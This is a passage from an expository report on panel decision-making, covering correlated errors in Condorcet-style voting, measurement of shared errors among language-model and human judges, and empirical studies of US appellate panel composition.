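Krishna Ladha, a political economist, did much of the early work on how much correlation the theorem allows. As Kaniovski summarizes, Ladha showed in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation stays below a limit, which gets stricter as the panel grows. A year later he studied interchangeable votes, where the chance of any pattern depends on how many members are right and not on which ones. Such votes behave as if members voted independently, all with the same probability of being right, and that probability varied from question to question. Pivato (2017) notes in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that one can read this varying probability as information that all the voters share.

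All three models in the table have this form. In 1995 Ladha also studied a standard contagion model, in which each vote makes later votes of the same kind more likely. Model B gives the same probabilities as one such model. The first member is right 70 percent of the time. The second is right 82 percent of the time if the first was right, and 42 percent if the first was wrong. An observer therefore can't tell from a tally of votes whether members influenced one another or found the same questions hard. In Ladha's contagion model, as in Model B, a group is right more often than an individual but never becomes infallible.

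Pivato gives a general condition for infallibility in the limit. For a panel of any composition, the variance of the average vote is

(average variance)/k + (1 − 1/k) × (average covariance between members).

The first part disappears as k grows, but the second remains unless the average covariance also shrinks to zero. If it does, and each member is more likely to be right than wrong, the share of correct votes settles above one half and the majority is almost surely correct. Pivato proves this for simple majority and many other voting rules. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The covariance never vanishes among the members who were right 55 percent of the time on every hard question, yet a large panel of them still gets everything right.

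Pivato also shows that if people's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the condition holds as long as the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. It can therefore hold even if a few people are very well connected. But a shared legal education links every judge who had it to every other, so the average covariance stays the same however many of them join the panel.

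Negative correlation would be better still, because one member would then tend to be right where another is wrong. Pivato suggests that the adversarial system of common-law trials rests on this idea. Negative correlation is limited on a small panel, though, because three members choosing between two answers cannot all disagree with one another.

Votes also become correlated when members copy a dominant colleague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model in which each member copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.7 before any copying. If members copy her 25 percent of the time, each is still right with probability 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 when she is wrong, so a very large panel will outvote her. If they copy her 40 percent of the time, that probability drops to 0.42, and a very large panel is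 wrong whenever she is. The panel is then right 70 percent of the time, no better than the leader alone. A very large panel stops correcting the leader's errors once members copy her more than about 29 percent of the time.

### Shared evidence

Members of a court can make the same errors even without a leader to follow, because they all read the same briefs. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) bases a theorem on this fact. In Condorcet's version, each vote is a separate signal about the truth, as if every juror had found her own clue. In most trials, however, all the jurors see the same evidence, so adding jurors adds interpretations of it but no new clues.

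They ask the reader to imagine knowing that a defendant is guilty and then learning that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The reader would conclude that the evidence must be badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent given the truth, as Condorcet assumed, the reader could learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to agree with this observer, whatever the evidence, and that jurors' misreadings are independent given the evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) prove that as a jury grows, it becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer. Its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is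 not misleading. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, adding jurors would not make a wrongful conviction less likely.

Suppose the evidence points to the correct answer in 90 percent of cases, and each member reads it as the ideal observer would 75 percent of the time. A member can be right by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, so each member's competence is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The correlation between errors is only about 0.11. A majority vote of nine members is right 86.1 percent of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90 percent. When the evidence misleads, one member errs 75 percent of the time and a panel of nine errs 95 percent of the time. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous vote of a thousand members would leave a one in ten chance of error.

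How far this applies to a constitutional panel depends on what counts as a correct reading. If the correct reading is what the words meant to readers in 1791, it is a historical fact, and the surviving pamphlets and dictionaries may support the wrong answer. If it is the reading that the text and precedents best support, the ideal observer is right by definition. The materials can't mislead the panel if it has all of them, and the ceiling on accuracy disappears. But the panel still needs members who are each more likely than not to find the best reading, whatever the materials, and who make their mistakes independently.

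### Judges who were trained alike

Shared training threatens those two requirements. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from communicating. The economists all see the same reassuring bank balance sheets and interpret them with the same theories, including the assumption that certain prices move largely independently. Preventing them from communicating removes neither influence. Judges who learned constitutional law from the same casebooks are in a similar position.

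The standard remedy is to hold fixed the evidence, the training and any other common causes of the members' votes. The remaining differences between their votes should then be independent. This restores Condorcet's assumption of independence but undermines his assumption of competence, that each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Judges may be right more often than wrong across all their cases, but they are unlikely to be on questions where their casebook was mistaken. The more common causes one holds fixed, the more certain it becomes that some combinations of them make members less accurate than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

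Dietrich and Spiekermann's repaired theorem allows for cases in which members do worse than chance. It still assumes that votes are independent given their common causes, but it replaces constant competence with a *tendency to competence*. Cases in which members are 60 percent likely to be right must be at least as common as cases in which they are 40 percent likely to be right, and the same must hold for 90 and 10 percent and every other pair that adds up to 100. A larger panel is then at least as accurate as a smaller one. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that circumstances make members more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that circumstances make them equally likely to be either.

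Model B meets this condition, so its column in the table rises slightly. Model C fails it because on more than half of the questions each member has a 42 percent chance of being right, and there are no questions on which that chance is 58 percent. Nothing offsets the hard questions, so adding members always makes the panel less accurate.

Judges trained alike would therefore break Condorcet's independence assumption, and Dietrich and List's version of it too, because a shared habit of reading makes members misread the same evidence in the same way. They would not meet Pivato's condition either. If one treats the training as a common cause and holds it fixed, the assumption that members are competent on every question fails instead. Whether they still have a tendency to competence is an empirical question that depends on how often and how badly the training misleads them. One can't settle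 it from an average correlation, and would need to give the members many questions with known answers and count how many members get each one right. On a question where shared training leaves each member with a 30 percent chance of being right, a panel of nine deciding by majority is right only about 10 percent of the time.

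## Measuring shared errors

Using only a spreadsheet and questions with known answers, a tester can count how many panel members get each question right. For a small panel, the tester can do the calculation by hand.

### The procedure

The tester asks each panel member the same questions separately and records a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. For example, three judges might each answer ten questions.

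| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Each judge is wrong on three questions out of ten. Judges A and B are both wrong on two of them, a share of 0.2. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The correlation is the difference between these two shares, divided by the variance of a single judge's errors:

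(0.2 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.52.

(If two members have different error rates, the divisor is the square root of the product of their variances.) The other two pairs give the same result, so the average correlation is 0.52 and the panel has 3/(1 + 2 × 0.52) ≈ 1.5 effective votes.

The last step compares the majority's accuracy with what it would be if the members erred independently. The majority is right on 60 percent of the questions, while a majority of three independent judges, each with a competence of 0.7, would be right on 78.4 percent. The tester can't skip this step, because the correlations alone don't determine the majority's accuracy. If Judge C's errors fell on questions 1, 2 and 5 instead, every correlation would stay at 0.52, but the majority would be right on 80 percent of the questions.

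When panel members differ in competence, a simulation replaces the formula for independent voters. A computer draws each member's vote at random using that member's own error rate, takes the majority, and repeats this thousands of times. If the simulation uses separate error rates for easy and hard questions, any remaining gap between the simulated and actual accuracy is not just the result of everyone finding the same questions hard.

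Ten questions are far too few for a reliable test. For one panel of language models, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 questions. A few random mistakes in the answer key have little effect on the results. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, flipped up to 10 percent of their reference answers at random, the average correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. Systematic mistakes are worse, which rules out using another language model's answers as the key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tried this and found that it inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the key, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever that model had made the same mistake.

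### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. He used 1,000 questions from each of three inference datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The vendor sold newspapers on the sidewalk" entails "The vendor was outdoors", but neither entails nor contradicts "The vendor had a permit". In the third, AlphaNLI, the model chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

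| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the majority vote fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent voters and did no better than the best model alone. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to the panel, since nobody can know which model is best without an answer key. But the panel did not need all nine members to reach this level, because an average panel of five already had 1.96 effective votes.

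Some shared errors may occur because some questions are hard for everybody. Kohli's simulation allowed for this by sorting the questions into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained only 6.8 percent of the gap on MNLI, and sorting them into ten groups explained 13.5 percent. Human disagreement may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for language models, so difficulty could account for a larger share. A larger share would make no difference to the litigant, because a question that is hard for all nine models produces the same wrong majority whatever makes it hard.

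Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of options or raising the temperature didn't make the votes more independent, and the panel still had between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. This suggests that asking AI interpreters for reasons may not make their votes more independent.

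Using models from different companies did not help much either. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.389, against about 0.436 for pairs from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. However, only two of the 36 pairs shared a family, so this comparison rests on little data.

Kohli also tried to improve the result by counting votes differently. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy closed less than 1 percent of the gap on MNLI. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent. A method that gave less weight to models with correlated errors closed about a fifth of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

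None of these questions was about law. Deciding what a sentence implies is closer to interpretation than most tests of language models are, but it involves no precedents or competing methods. The models are also no longer the strongest available. An "error" here is an answer that differs from the one most annotators gave. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third with the most disagreement among people. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

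Kohli reports that human panels do about twice as well, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. He simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each question. This treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether particular people, such as graduates of one law school, make the same mistakes. The answer key also favors the humans because it is the majority answer of these same annotators, and a large enough panel drawn from them would nearly always match it.

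### Larger and newer tests

Kim and colleagues covered far more models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

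The rate at which interpreters who are wrong choose the same wrong answer is different from the correlation of their errors, and on a yes-or-no question it is always 100 percent. It matters when a clause has several possible readings and the one with the most votes wins, because wrong votes do less harm if they are split among different readings. The best evidence on legal questions measures this rate. Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of their 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent.

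Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. This suggested that better models would make less independent panels, and Hossain and colleagues have since tested newer models on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three had about 1.4 effective votes. Each model made only about 30 errors, which leaves the correlation uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68). On a second set of 300 questions, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average model.

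A designer who chooses members to maximize the number of effective votes could end up with a worse panel. In the main test, ten votes from five smaller models, each with two prompts, had an average correlation of only 0.21 and counted as 3.5 effective votes. But the individual votes were right only about 63 percent of the time on the 400 questions, so that panel would be a poor choice. Adding five small models to six of the strongest ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to imitate a subgroup failing together. The implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as majority decisions became less reliable.

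*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports a less discouraging result. Seven models checked product descriptions, each with three different prompts. The average correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority still matched the final labels 95 percent of the time, and no single configuration did better. But most of those labels had become final only because the majority agreed with them, and the task was easier than constitutional interpretation. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-model jury beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

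Findings about model families also differ somewhat. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports that pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5 percent of legal questions and pairs from the same family on 11.4 percent. That looks better than Kohli's result, but more disagreement doesn't establish that the models' errors are independent, because two models also disagree more if one of them is worse.

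Comparisons with people are weak here too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models that forecast events, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An error here is how far a forecast missed. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction, so the 0.77 isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.391.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

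Kohli's data show how much confidence each vote split on a nine-member panel deserved. The table leaves out 111 MNLI questions on which all three answers received votes.

| Vote | Questions | Majority right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

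Unanimity was still the best sign of a correct answer. But when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Their agreement therefore provided about as much evidence as agreement among three independent judges with the same average competence, who would be right about 90 percent of the time when they agreed on a yes-or-no question.

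A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. Suppose that on 95 percent of questions, nine members vote independently and each is right 70 percent of the time. On the other 5 percent, a habit from their shared training makes all nine give the same answer, which is right half the time. An 8–1 majority is then wrong in about 0.3 percent of cases, and a 9–0 majority in about 28 percent. The difference arises because a single dissent rules out the shared habit, while a unanimous vote does not.

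*Too good to be true* (2016) works through the same effect for witnesses at a police line-up. Honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty person, so a long run of identifications suggests that something was wrong with the line-up. If just one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this with an ancient judicial rule. According to the Talmud, if every member of the Sanhedrin, the Jewish high court, voted to convict, the defendant went free. (The reason the Talmud gives is that the court had to postpone sentence in the hope of finding arguments for the defense, and a unanimous court had no one left to find them.)

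Kohli's models, by contrast, were most accurate when they all agreed. A designer can't assume that another panel will follow either pattern. The only way to find out is to have someone check a random sample of unanimous decisions, which most review procedures ignore. In such a check by Scarinci and colleagues, an expert reviewed 100 labels on which all 21 votes had agreed and overturned none. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent.

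### The Rehnquist Court's 4.68 justices

The best-known figure for a human court comes from a 2003 study by the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich. He studied the US Supreme Court under Chief Justice William Rehnquist, when its membership had not changed for eight years. He concluded that the court "acts as if composed of 4.68 ideal justices", according to the abstract reproduced in the University of Pennsylvania's *Linear Algebra and the Supreme Court*. His ideal justices vote as unpredictably as tossed coins, so the figure measures how unpredictable the court's votes are, not its effective number of votes.

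Edelman explains the calculation in *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*. Sirovich recorded which justices were in the majority in each case. He then computed the *entropy* of this record, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn who was in the majority. Adding one to the entropy gives the number of justices the court counts as. If the same majority formed every time, the entropy would be 0 and the court would count as one justice. With two equally common majorities, it would count as two. Nine justices can form 256 majorities, and if all of them were equally common, the court would count as nine. The actual entropy was 3.68, so the court counted as 4.68 justices.

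The number depends heavily on which cases are included and what counts as agreement. The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers* reports that 47 percent of the 468 decisions were unanimous, and that excluding them raised the number to 6.2. Sirovich had also dropped 30 percent of the court's cases because the vote was incomplete or ambiguous. He counted a justice as part of the majority even if she agreed with the result for different reasons. Edelman instead counted the groups of justices who signed the same opinion, and got 6.87.

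No version of this number measures shared error, because Sirovich had no set of correct answers to compare the votes with. Judges can vote alike because they make the same mistakes or because they are all correct. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" in half of all cases, and two judges are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. They will cast the same vote in 82 percent of cases, and the correlation between their votes will be 0.64, even though the correlation between their errors is zero. Two judges who toss coins have uncorrelated votes, but each is right only half the time. Edelman repeats Sirovich's remark that nine coin-flipping monkeys would produce the highest possible number. He adds that a court that always split five to four along the same lines would produce the same number as one that was always unanimous.

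### When nobody has the answer

In a constitutional court's hardest cases, the designer is in Sirovich's position. The two judges who agree in 82 percent of cases could each be right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. They could also each be right only half the time, if both were right in 41 percent of cases and both wrong in another 41 percent. The votes would look the same either way. Statistical methods that infer competence from patterns of agreement avoid this problem by assuming something about how errors are related, which is what the designer wants to learn.

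Disagreement is more informative, because it implies a minimum error rate. If a question has one right answer and two judges answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who disagree in 20 percent of cases must therefore have an average error rate of at least 10 percent, whichever of them is right. A minimum can be calculated even if the judges decide different cases. If a court assigns cases at random and one judge rules for the government in 30 percent of them and another in 50 percent, they would disagree on at least 20 percent of the docket. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, argues that data on decisions can support objective but limited conclusions of this kind, even though nobody can observe the law directly. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, uses the several stages of the process to show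 that judges would disagree in at least 17 percent of cases, which is a lot given that they approve only 14 percent on average. But disagreement can't reveal cases in which every judge makes the same mistake.

The designer has to measure shared errors indirectly. One way is to test members on the checkable parts of a contested case, such as what a precedent held or whether a word had a certain sense in 1791. Members who repeatedly make the same mistakes on these questions probably share other errors. It is riskier to infer that members who err independently on these questions also do so elsewhere, because they might still make the same mistakes about liberty.

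The tester can also score the panel more than once. Suppose historians write a key for the original meaning of some disputed clauses, and a survey supplies one for their present meaning. The members can then interpret the clauses by each method in turn, and the tester can compute how correlated their errors are under each key. If the correlation is high under both, the panel has a problem whichever method the court adopts. If it is high under only one, the choice of method also affects how many members the panel needs.

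The tester can also check, without an answer key, whether the members' votes are as divided as those of competent readers. Kohli compared the nine models' votes with the hundred human labels on each MNLI question. Matching the human proportions would have meant changing 19 percent of the models' votes on the questions where people agreed most, and 34.5 percent on those where they disagreed most. Part of this gap is due to chance, since nine votes can rarely reproduce the proportions of a hundred, and they miss by more when opinion is divided. To estimate that part, the tester can repeatedly draw nine human labels at random and measure how far their proportions usually fall from those of the full hundred.

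## Choosing judges: evidence from appellate panels

In June 2007 a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the George W. Bush administration could not indefinitely imprison a legal resident it suspected of being an enemy combatant. Clinton had appointed both judges in the majority, and Bush had appointed the dissenter. The full court had equal numbers of Democratic and Republican appointees, so a different panel might well have ruled for the government. Two months later the full court vacated the decision and agreed to rehear the case. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, uses the case to show how the choice of judges can decide who wins.

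Researchers have good evidence on how much the combination of judges on a panel matters, because US courts of appeals assign judges to panels almost at random. But they have very little evidence on which combinations make fewer errors, because nobody has a list of correct answers to the cases.

### Assignment by lot

If a chief judge gave the hardest cases to the best judges, higher courts might overturn those judges more often, and a simple comparison would rank them last. Assigning cases by lottery avoids this problem. Each type of panel then gets equally strong appeals, apart from chance, even though no database records how strong an appeal is, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the judges.

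Random assignment also lets researchers separate a judge's own leanings from her colleagues' influence. The same judge hears similar cases, sometimes with two colleagues who share her leanings and sometimes with two who lean the other way. If her votes change depending on who sits with her, her colleagues caused the change. Researchers call this a *panel effect*.

Most studies sort judges by the party of the president who appointed them. This measure is crude because presidents sometimes appoint moderates. It also combines all the differences between the two groups of appointees. Democratic presidents have appointed more women, for example, so a difference between the parties' appointees could partly be a difference between men and women.

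Judges aren't assigned to panels perfectly at random. *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (Chilton and Levy, 2015) compared real panels with randomly generated ones and found evidence that the real ones were not random. Levy then interviewed 35 judges and administrators to learn how courts make assignments. Courts departed from chance mostly for mundane reasons, such as working around vacations, avoiding giving a judge several sittings in a row, accommodating semi-retired judges and replacing judges who have a conflict of interest.

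Such departures bias a study only if they link certain judges to certain cases. For example, if semi-retired judges were more often one party's appointees and a court spared them its longest cases, panels with more of that party's appointees would get simpler appeals. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024, revised March 2026) looked for patterns like this in over 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020. They found no significant differences between the appeals that reached different types of panel, either in the kind of case or in the trial judge's party, sex, race, age or experience. This is reassuring, though they could compare only what the records contain.

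### Results by type of panel

In the best-known study, the 2003 working paper *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade chose subjects on which they expected the parties to disagree, such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. A ruling for a worker who alleged sex discrimination, for example, counted as liberal. Panels of three Democratic appointees made liberal rulings 61 percent of the time, and panels of three Republican appointees 34 percent. According to Kastellec, the team's 2006 book, which covered more than 6,000 cases, put the gap at 26 points, close to the working paper's 27.

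There were exceptions. Appointees of the two parties voted essentially alike in criminal appeals, disputes over the taking of private property, and challenges to federal power. In abortion and death-penalty cases they voted differently, but their colleagues did not affect their votes. The abstract of the 2004 published version reports the same exceptions.

In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2025) extended the analysis to about 640,000 decisions, most on subjects with no obvious political side. Her 2024 draft, which used about 670,000, gives estimates by type of panel. In about 550,000 of those cases, judges might have seen one side as weaker, such as a prisoner, an immigrant, a criminal defendant or an individual suing a company. That side won more often when the panel had more Democratic appointees.

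Cohen and Dehejia asked whether panels also go easier on trial judges from their own party. The last two columns of the table show their estimates for published opinions after 2000.

| Appointees on the panel | Liberal rulings on contested subjects (Sunstein and colleagues) | Wins for the weaker side (Cohen) | Reversals of Republican-appointed trial judges (Cohen and Dehejia) | Reversals of Democratic-appointed trial judges (Cohen and Dehejia) |
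|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican | 34% | 13% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 14% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 16% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| Three Democratic | 61% | 20% | 47.5% | 46.0% |

Appellate panels only slightly favor trial judges appointed by their own party. All-Democratic panels reversed Republican-appointed trial judges 1.6 percentage points more often than Democratic-appointed ones, and all-Republican panels reversed Democratic-appointed judges 1.3 points more often than Republican-appointed ones. There was no clear sign of this favoritism before 2000. It is concentrated in politically charged subjects, which suggests a difference in legal philosophy more than loyalty to fellow appointees. Judges who joined the bench before 2000 show it too, so new appointments can't fully explain the change.

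The larger data also contradict one of the early exceptions. In Cohen's 200,000 criminal appeals, defendants won 11 percent of the time before all-Republican panels and 16 percent of the time before all-Democratic ones. The earlier study covered far fewer cases and looked only at published opinions.

These numbers can change over time. Kastellec studied a random sample of published decisions from 1961 to 2002 and found that all-Democratic and all-Republican panels began to differ only in the 1980s. Before the Second World War, Republican appointees voted slightly more liberally than Democratic ones.

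### What the percentages show about influence

Sunstein and colleagues point out that two judges from one party have enough votes to decide a case. They infer that a lone judge from the other party has a large disciplining effect, because panels with two Democratic appointees still made fewer liberal rulings than panels with three.

That inference is premature, because two Democratic appointees sometimes disagree, and the third judge then decides the case. If Democratic appointees voted liberal 57.4 percent of the time, Republican appointees did so 39.1 percent of the time, and no judge influenced another, panels with zero, one, two and three Democratic appointees would make liberal rulings in 34, 43, 52 and 61 percent of cases. The actual figures were 34, 39, 50 and 61 percent. Most of the pattern could therefore arise without judges influencing each other.

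The same calculation weakens their claim that like-minded judges push one another to extremes, an effect psychologists call *group polarization*. Three judges with the same leaning will produce more lopsided results than a mixed panel simply because there are three of them. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), Epstein, Landes and Posner report no group polarization.

The votes of individual judges are better evidence of influence. In many subjects, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees was no more likely to cast a liberal vote than a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees. In the subjects where party mattered, the party of a judge's two colleagues usually predicted her vote at least as well as her own party did. Independent voting can't explain this, because random assignment gave her similar cases whoever her colleagues were.

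Cohen found that the content of unanimous decisions also changed with the makeup of the panel. This is evidence against the argument of Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, two former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, that politics could matter little on courts whose judges nearly always agree. About 97 percent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous. Yet if the same cases went to both an all-Republican and an all-Democratic panel, at least 7 percent of those with a weaker side would come out differently, more than twice the share of cases with a dissent. A 3–0 vote is therefore weak evidence that three other judges would have decided the case the same way.

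### Women and black judges on the panel

Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, compared male and female judges in similar cases across 13 areas of law and found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, male judges were about 10 percentage points less likely than female judges to rule for the person alleging discrimination. Men were also significantly more likely to rule for that person when they sat with a woman, and Kastellec cites two other studies of discrimination cases with the same result.

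The main study on race is Kastellec's *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013). Black judges voted to uphold affirmative-action programs significantly more often than other judges did. Adding one black judge to an otherwise non-black panel made it nearly certain that the panel would uphold the program. This effect is far larger than any in the table, but it concerns a much narrower subject.

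The effects seem to disappear outside such subjects. Across all of Cohen's cases with a weaker side, having at least one woman or one minority judge on the panel changed that side's chances by less than a percentage point. Cohen and Dehejia found no sign that panels with more women treated female trial judges differently. A designer who wants members with different backgrounds should ask which kinds of cases the panel will hear, because a given background may matter in only some of them.

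### Why a colleague changes a vote

A judge may change her vote because a colleague persuades her. If so, influence should be strongest where the colleague knows something the others don't. The results on sex fit this explanation well. The difference appeared in only one of the 13 areas, and it should have appeared in more if women on the bench simply had more liberal views or wanted to represent women generally. Boyd, Epstein and Martin conclude that women bring information about discrimination that their male colleagues lack.

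Cross and Tiller (1998) proposed a less flattering explanation in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*. A lone judge from the other party is a potential whistleblower. If her colleagues ignore a precedent to get the result they want, she can expose them in a dissent and attract the attention of a higher court. She should then have influence mainly when the law supports her position.

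They tested this on the *Chevron* doctrine, which until 2024 told courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Panels whose majority was politically inclined against the agency's decision followed the doctrine more often when they included a judge from the other party. The whistleblower account predicts this result, but so does persuasion, since a judge with precedent on her side also has the better argument.

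Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, separated some of these accounts by considering who might review a panel's decision. If judges fear review, a colleague's influence should vary with the leanings of the reviewing body, whereas the force of a good argument should not. In sex-discrimination cases, Kim found no sign that the Supreme Court's leanings mattered, but judges who were outnumbered on their panel did vote differently depending on where the full court of appeals stood.

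That makes sense because the Supreme Court rarely reviews panel decisions. It decided about 70 cases in 2020, while the courts of appeals decided tens of thousands. The full circuit court is closer to the panel and can act within weeks, as the Fourth Circuit did in the 2007 detention case. National Law Review's *Ten Years of En Banc Decisions* (2025) reports that the party of the panel's members also affects full-court review in the Sixth Circuit. Kim's result is evidence against persuasion as the only explanation, but it comes from one area of law.

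The remaining explanation is that judges who disagree often go along anyway, because dissenting takes work and annoys colleagues. Sunstein and colleagues call a vote a "collegial concurrence" when a judge casts it because the other two agree, whether she defers to their opinion or merely thinks a dissent is not worth the trouble.

Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, reanalyzed earlier studies, most of which had measured how a judge's vote changes with her colleagues' party, sex or race. He argued that she is influenced by how they vote instead. Measured this way, the influence was much the same across very different kinds of case. Each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way.

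Suppose a Democratic appointee is 15 percentage points more likely than a Republican one to vote for the worker in a discrimination case. Replacing one Republican colleague with a Democratic one then makes a judge about 0.4 × 15 = 6 points more likely to do so. In a subject where the two parties' appointees differ by only 2 points, the same 0.4 multiplier would produce a panel effect of less than 1 point. Studies could therefore report large panel effects in some subjects and none in others, even if judges were equally keen to agree with their colleagues in all of them.

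A general habit of consensus should exert a uniform pull on judges' votes, while the effects of persuasion and whistleblowing should vary more with the subject and the state of the law. Fischman thinks consensus can account for nearly all the dependence between judges' votes. The abortion and death-penalty cases don't fit this view well, since judges there differed by party and still seemed unaffected by their colleagues. Studies of final votes also can't distinguish a judge who agreed from the start from one who switched after the conference.

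Why a would-be dissenter stays silent matters to the panel's designer. If a colleague persuaded the judge, the panel has used her knowledge, but if she merely went along, it has lost a vote that others might have taken as a warning about the case.

### Unpublished decisions

Most older studies used only published opinions, which bind later panels and are easy to find. But in Cohen's data, 78 percent of the decisions with a weaker side were unpublished, and unpublished decisions tend to be routine. Edwards called omitting them "a glaring mistake", because politics should matter least in those cases.

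He was partly right. In published cases, the weaker side won 29 percent of the time before all-Republican panels, and all-Democratic panels raised this by nearly half, or 13 percentage points. In unpublished cases, the weaker side won 10 percent of the time before all-Republican panels, and all-Democratic panels again raised this by nearly half, but that was only about 5 points. A study of published opinions alone would therefore get the relative effect about right but greatly overstate the number of litigants affected.

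Judges also choose which opinions to publish, and this can make panels look different when they decide cases alike. Suppose two types of panel each hear 100 similar appeals and reverse 20. The first type publishes all 20 reversals and 20 of the decisions in which it upheld the lower court, so half of its published opinions are reversals. The second publishes ten reversals and 20 decisions upholding the lower court, so a third are reversals. Someone who read only the published opinions would wrongly conclude that the first type reverses more often.

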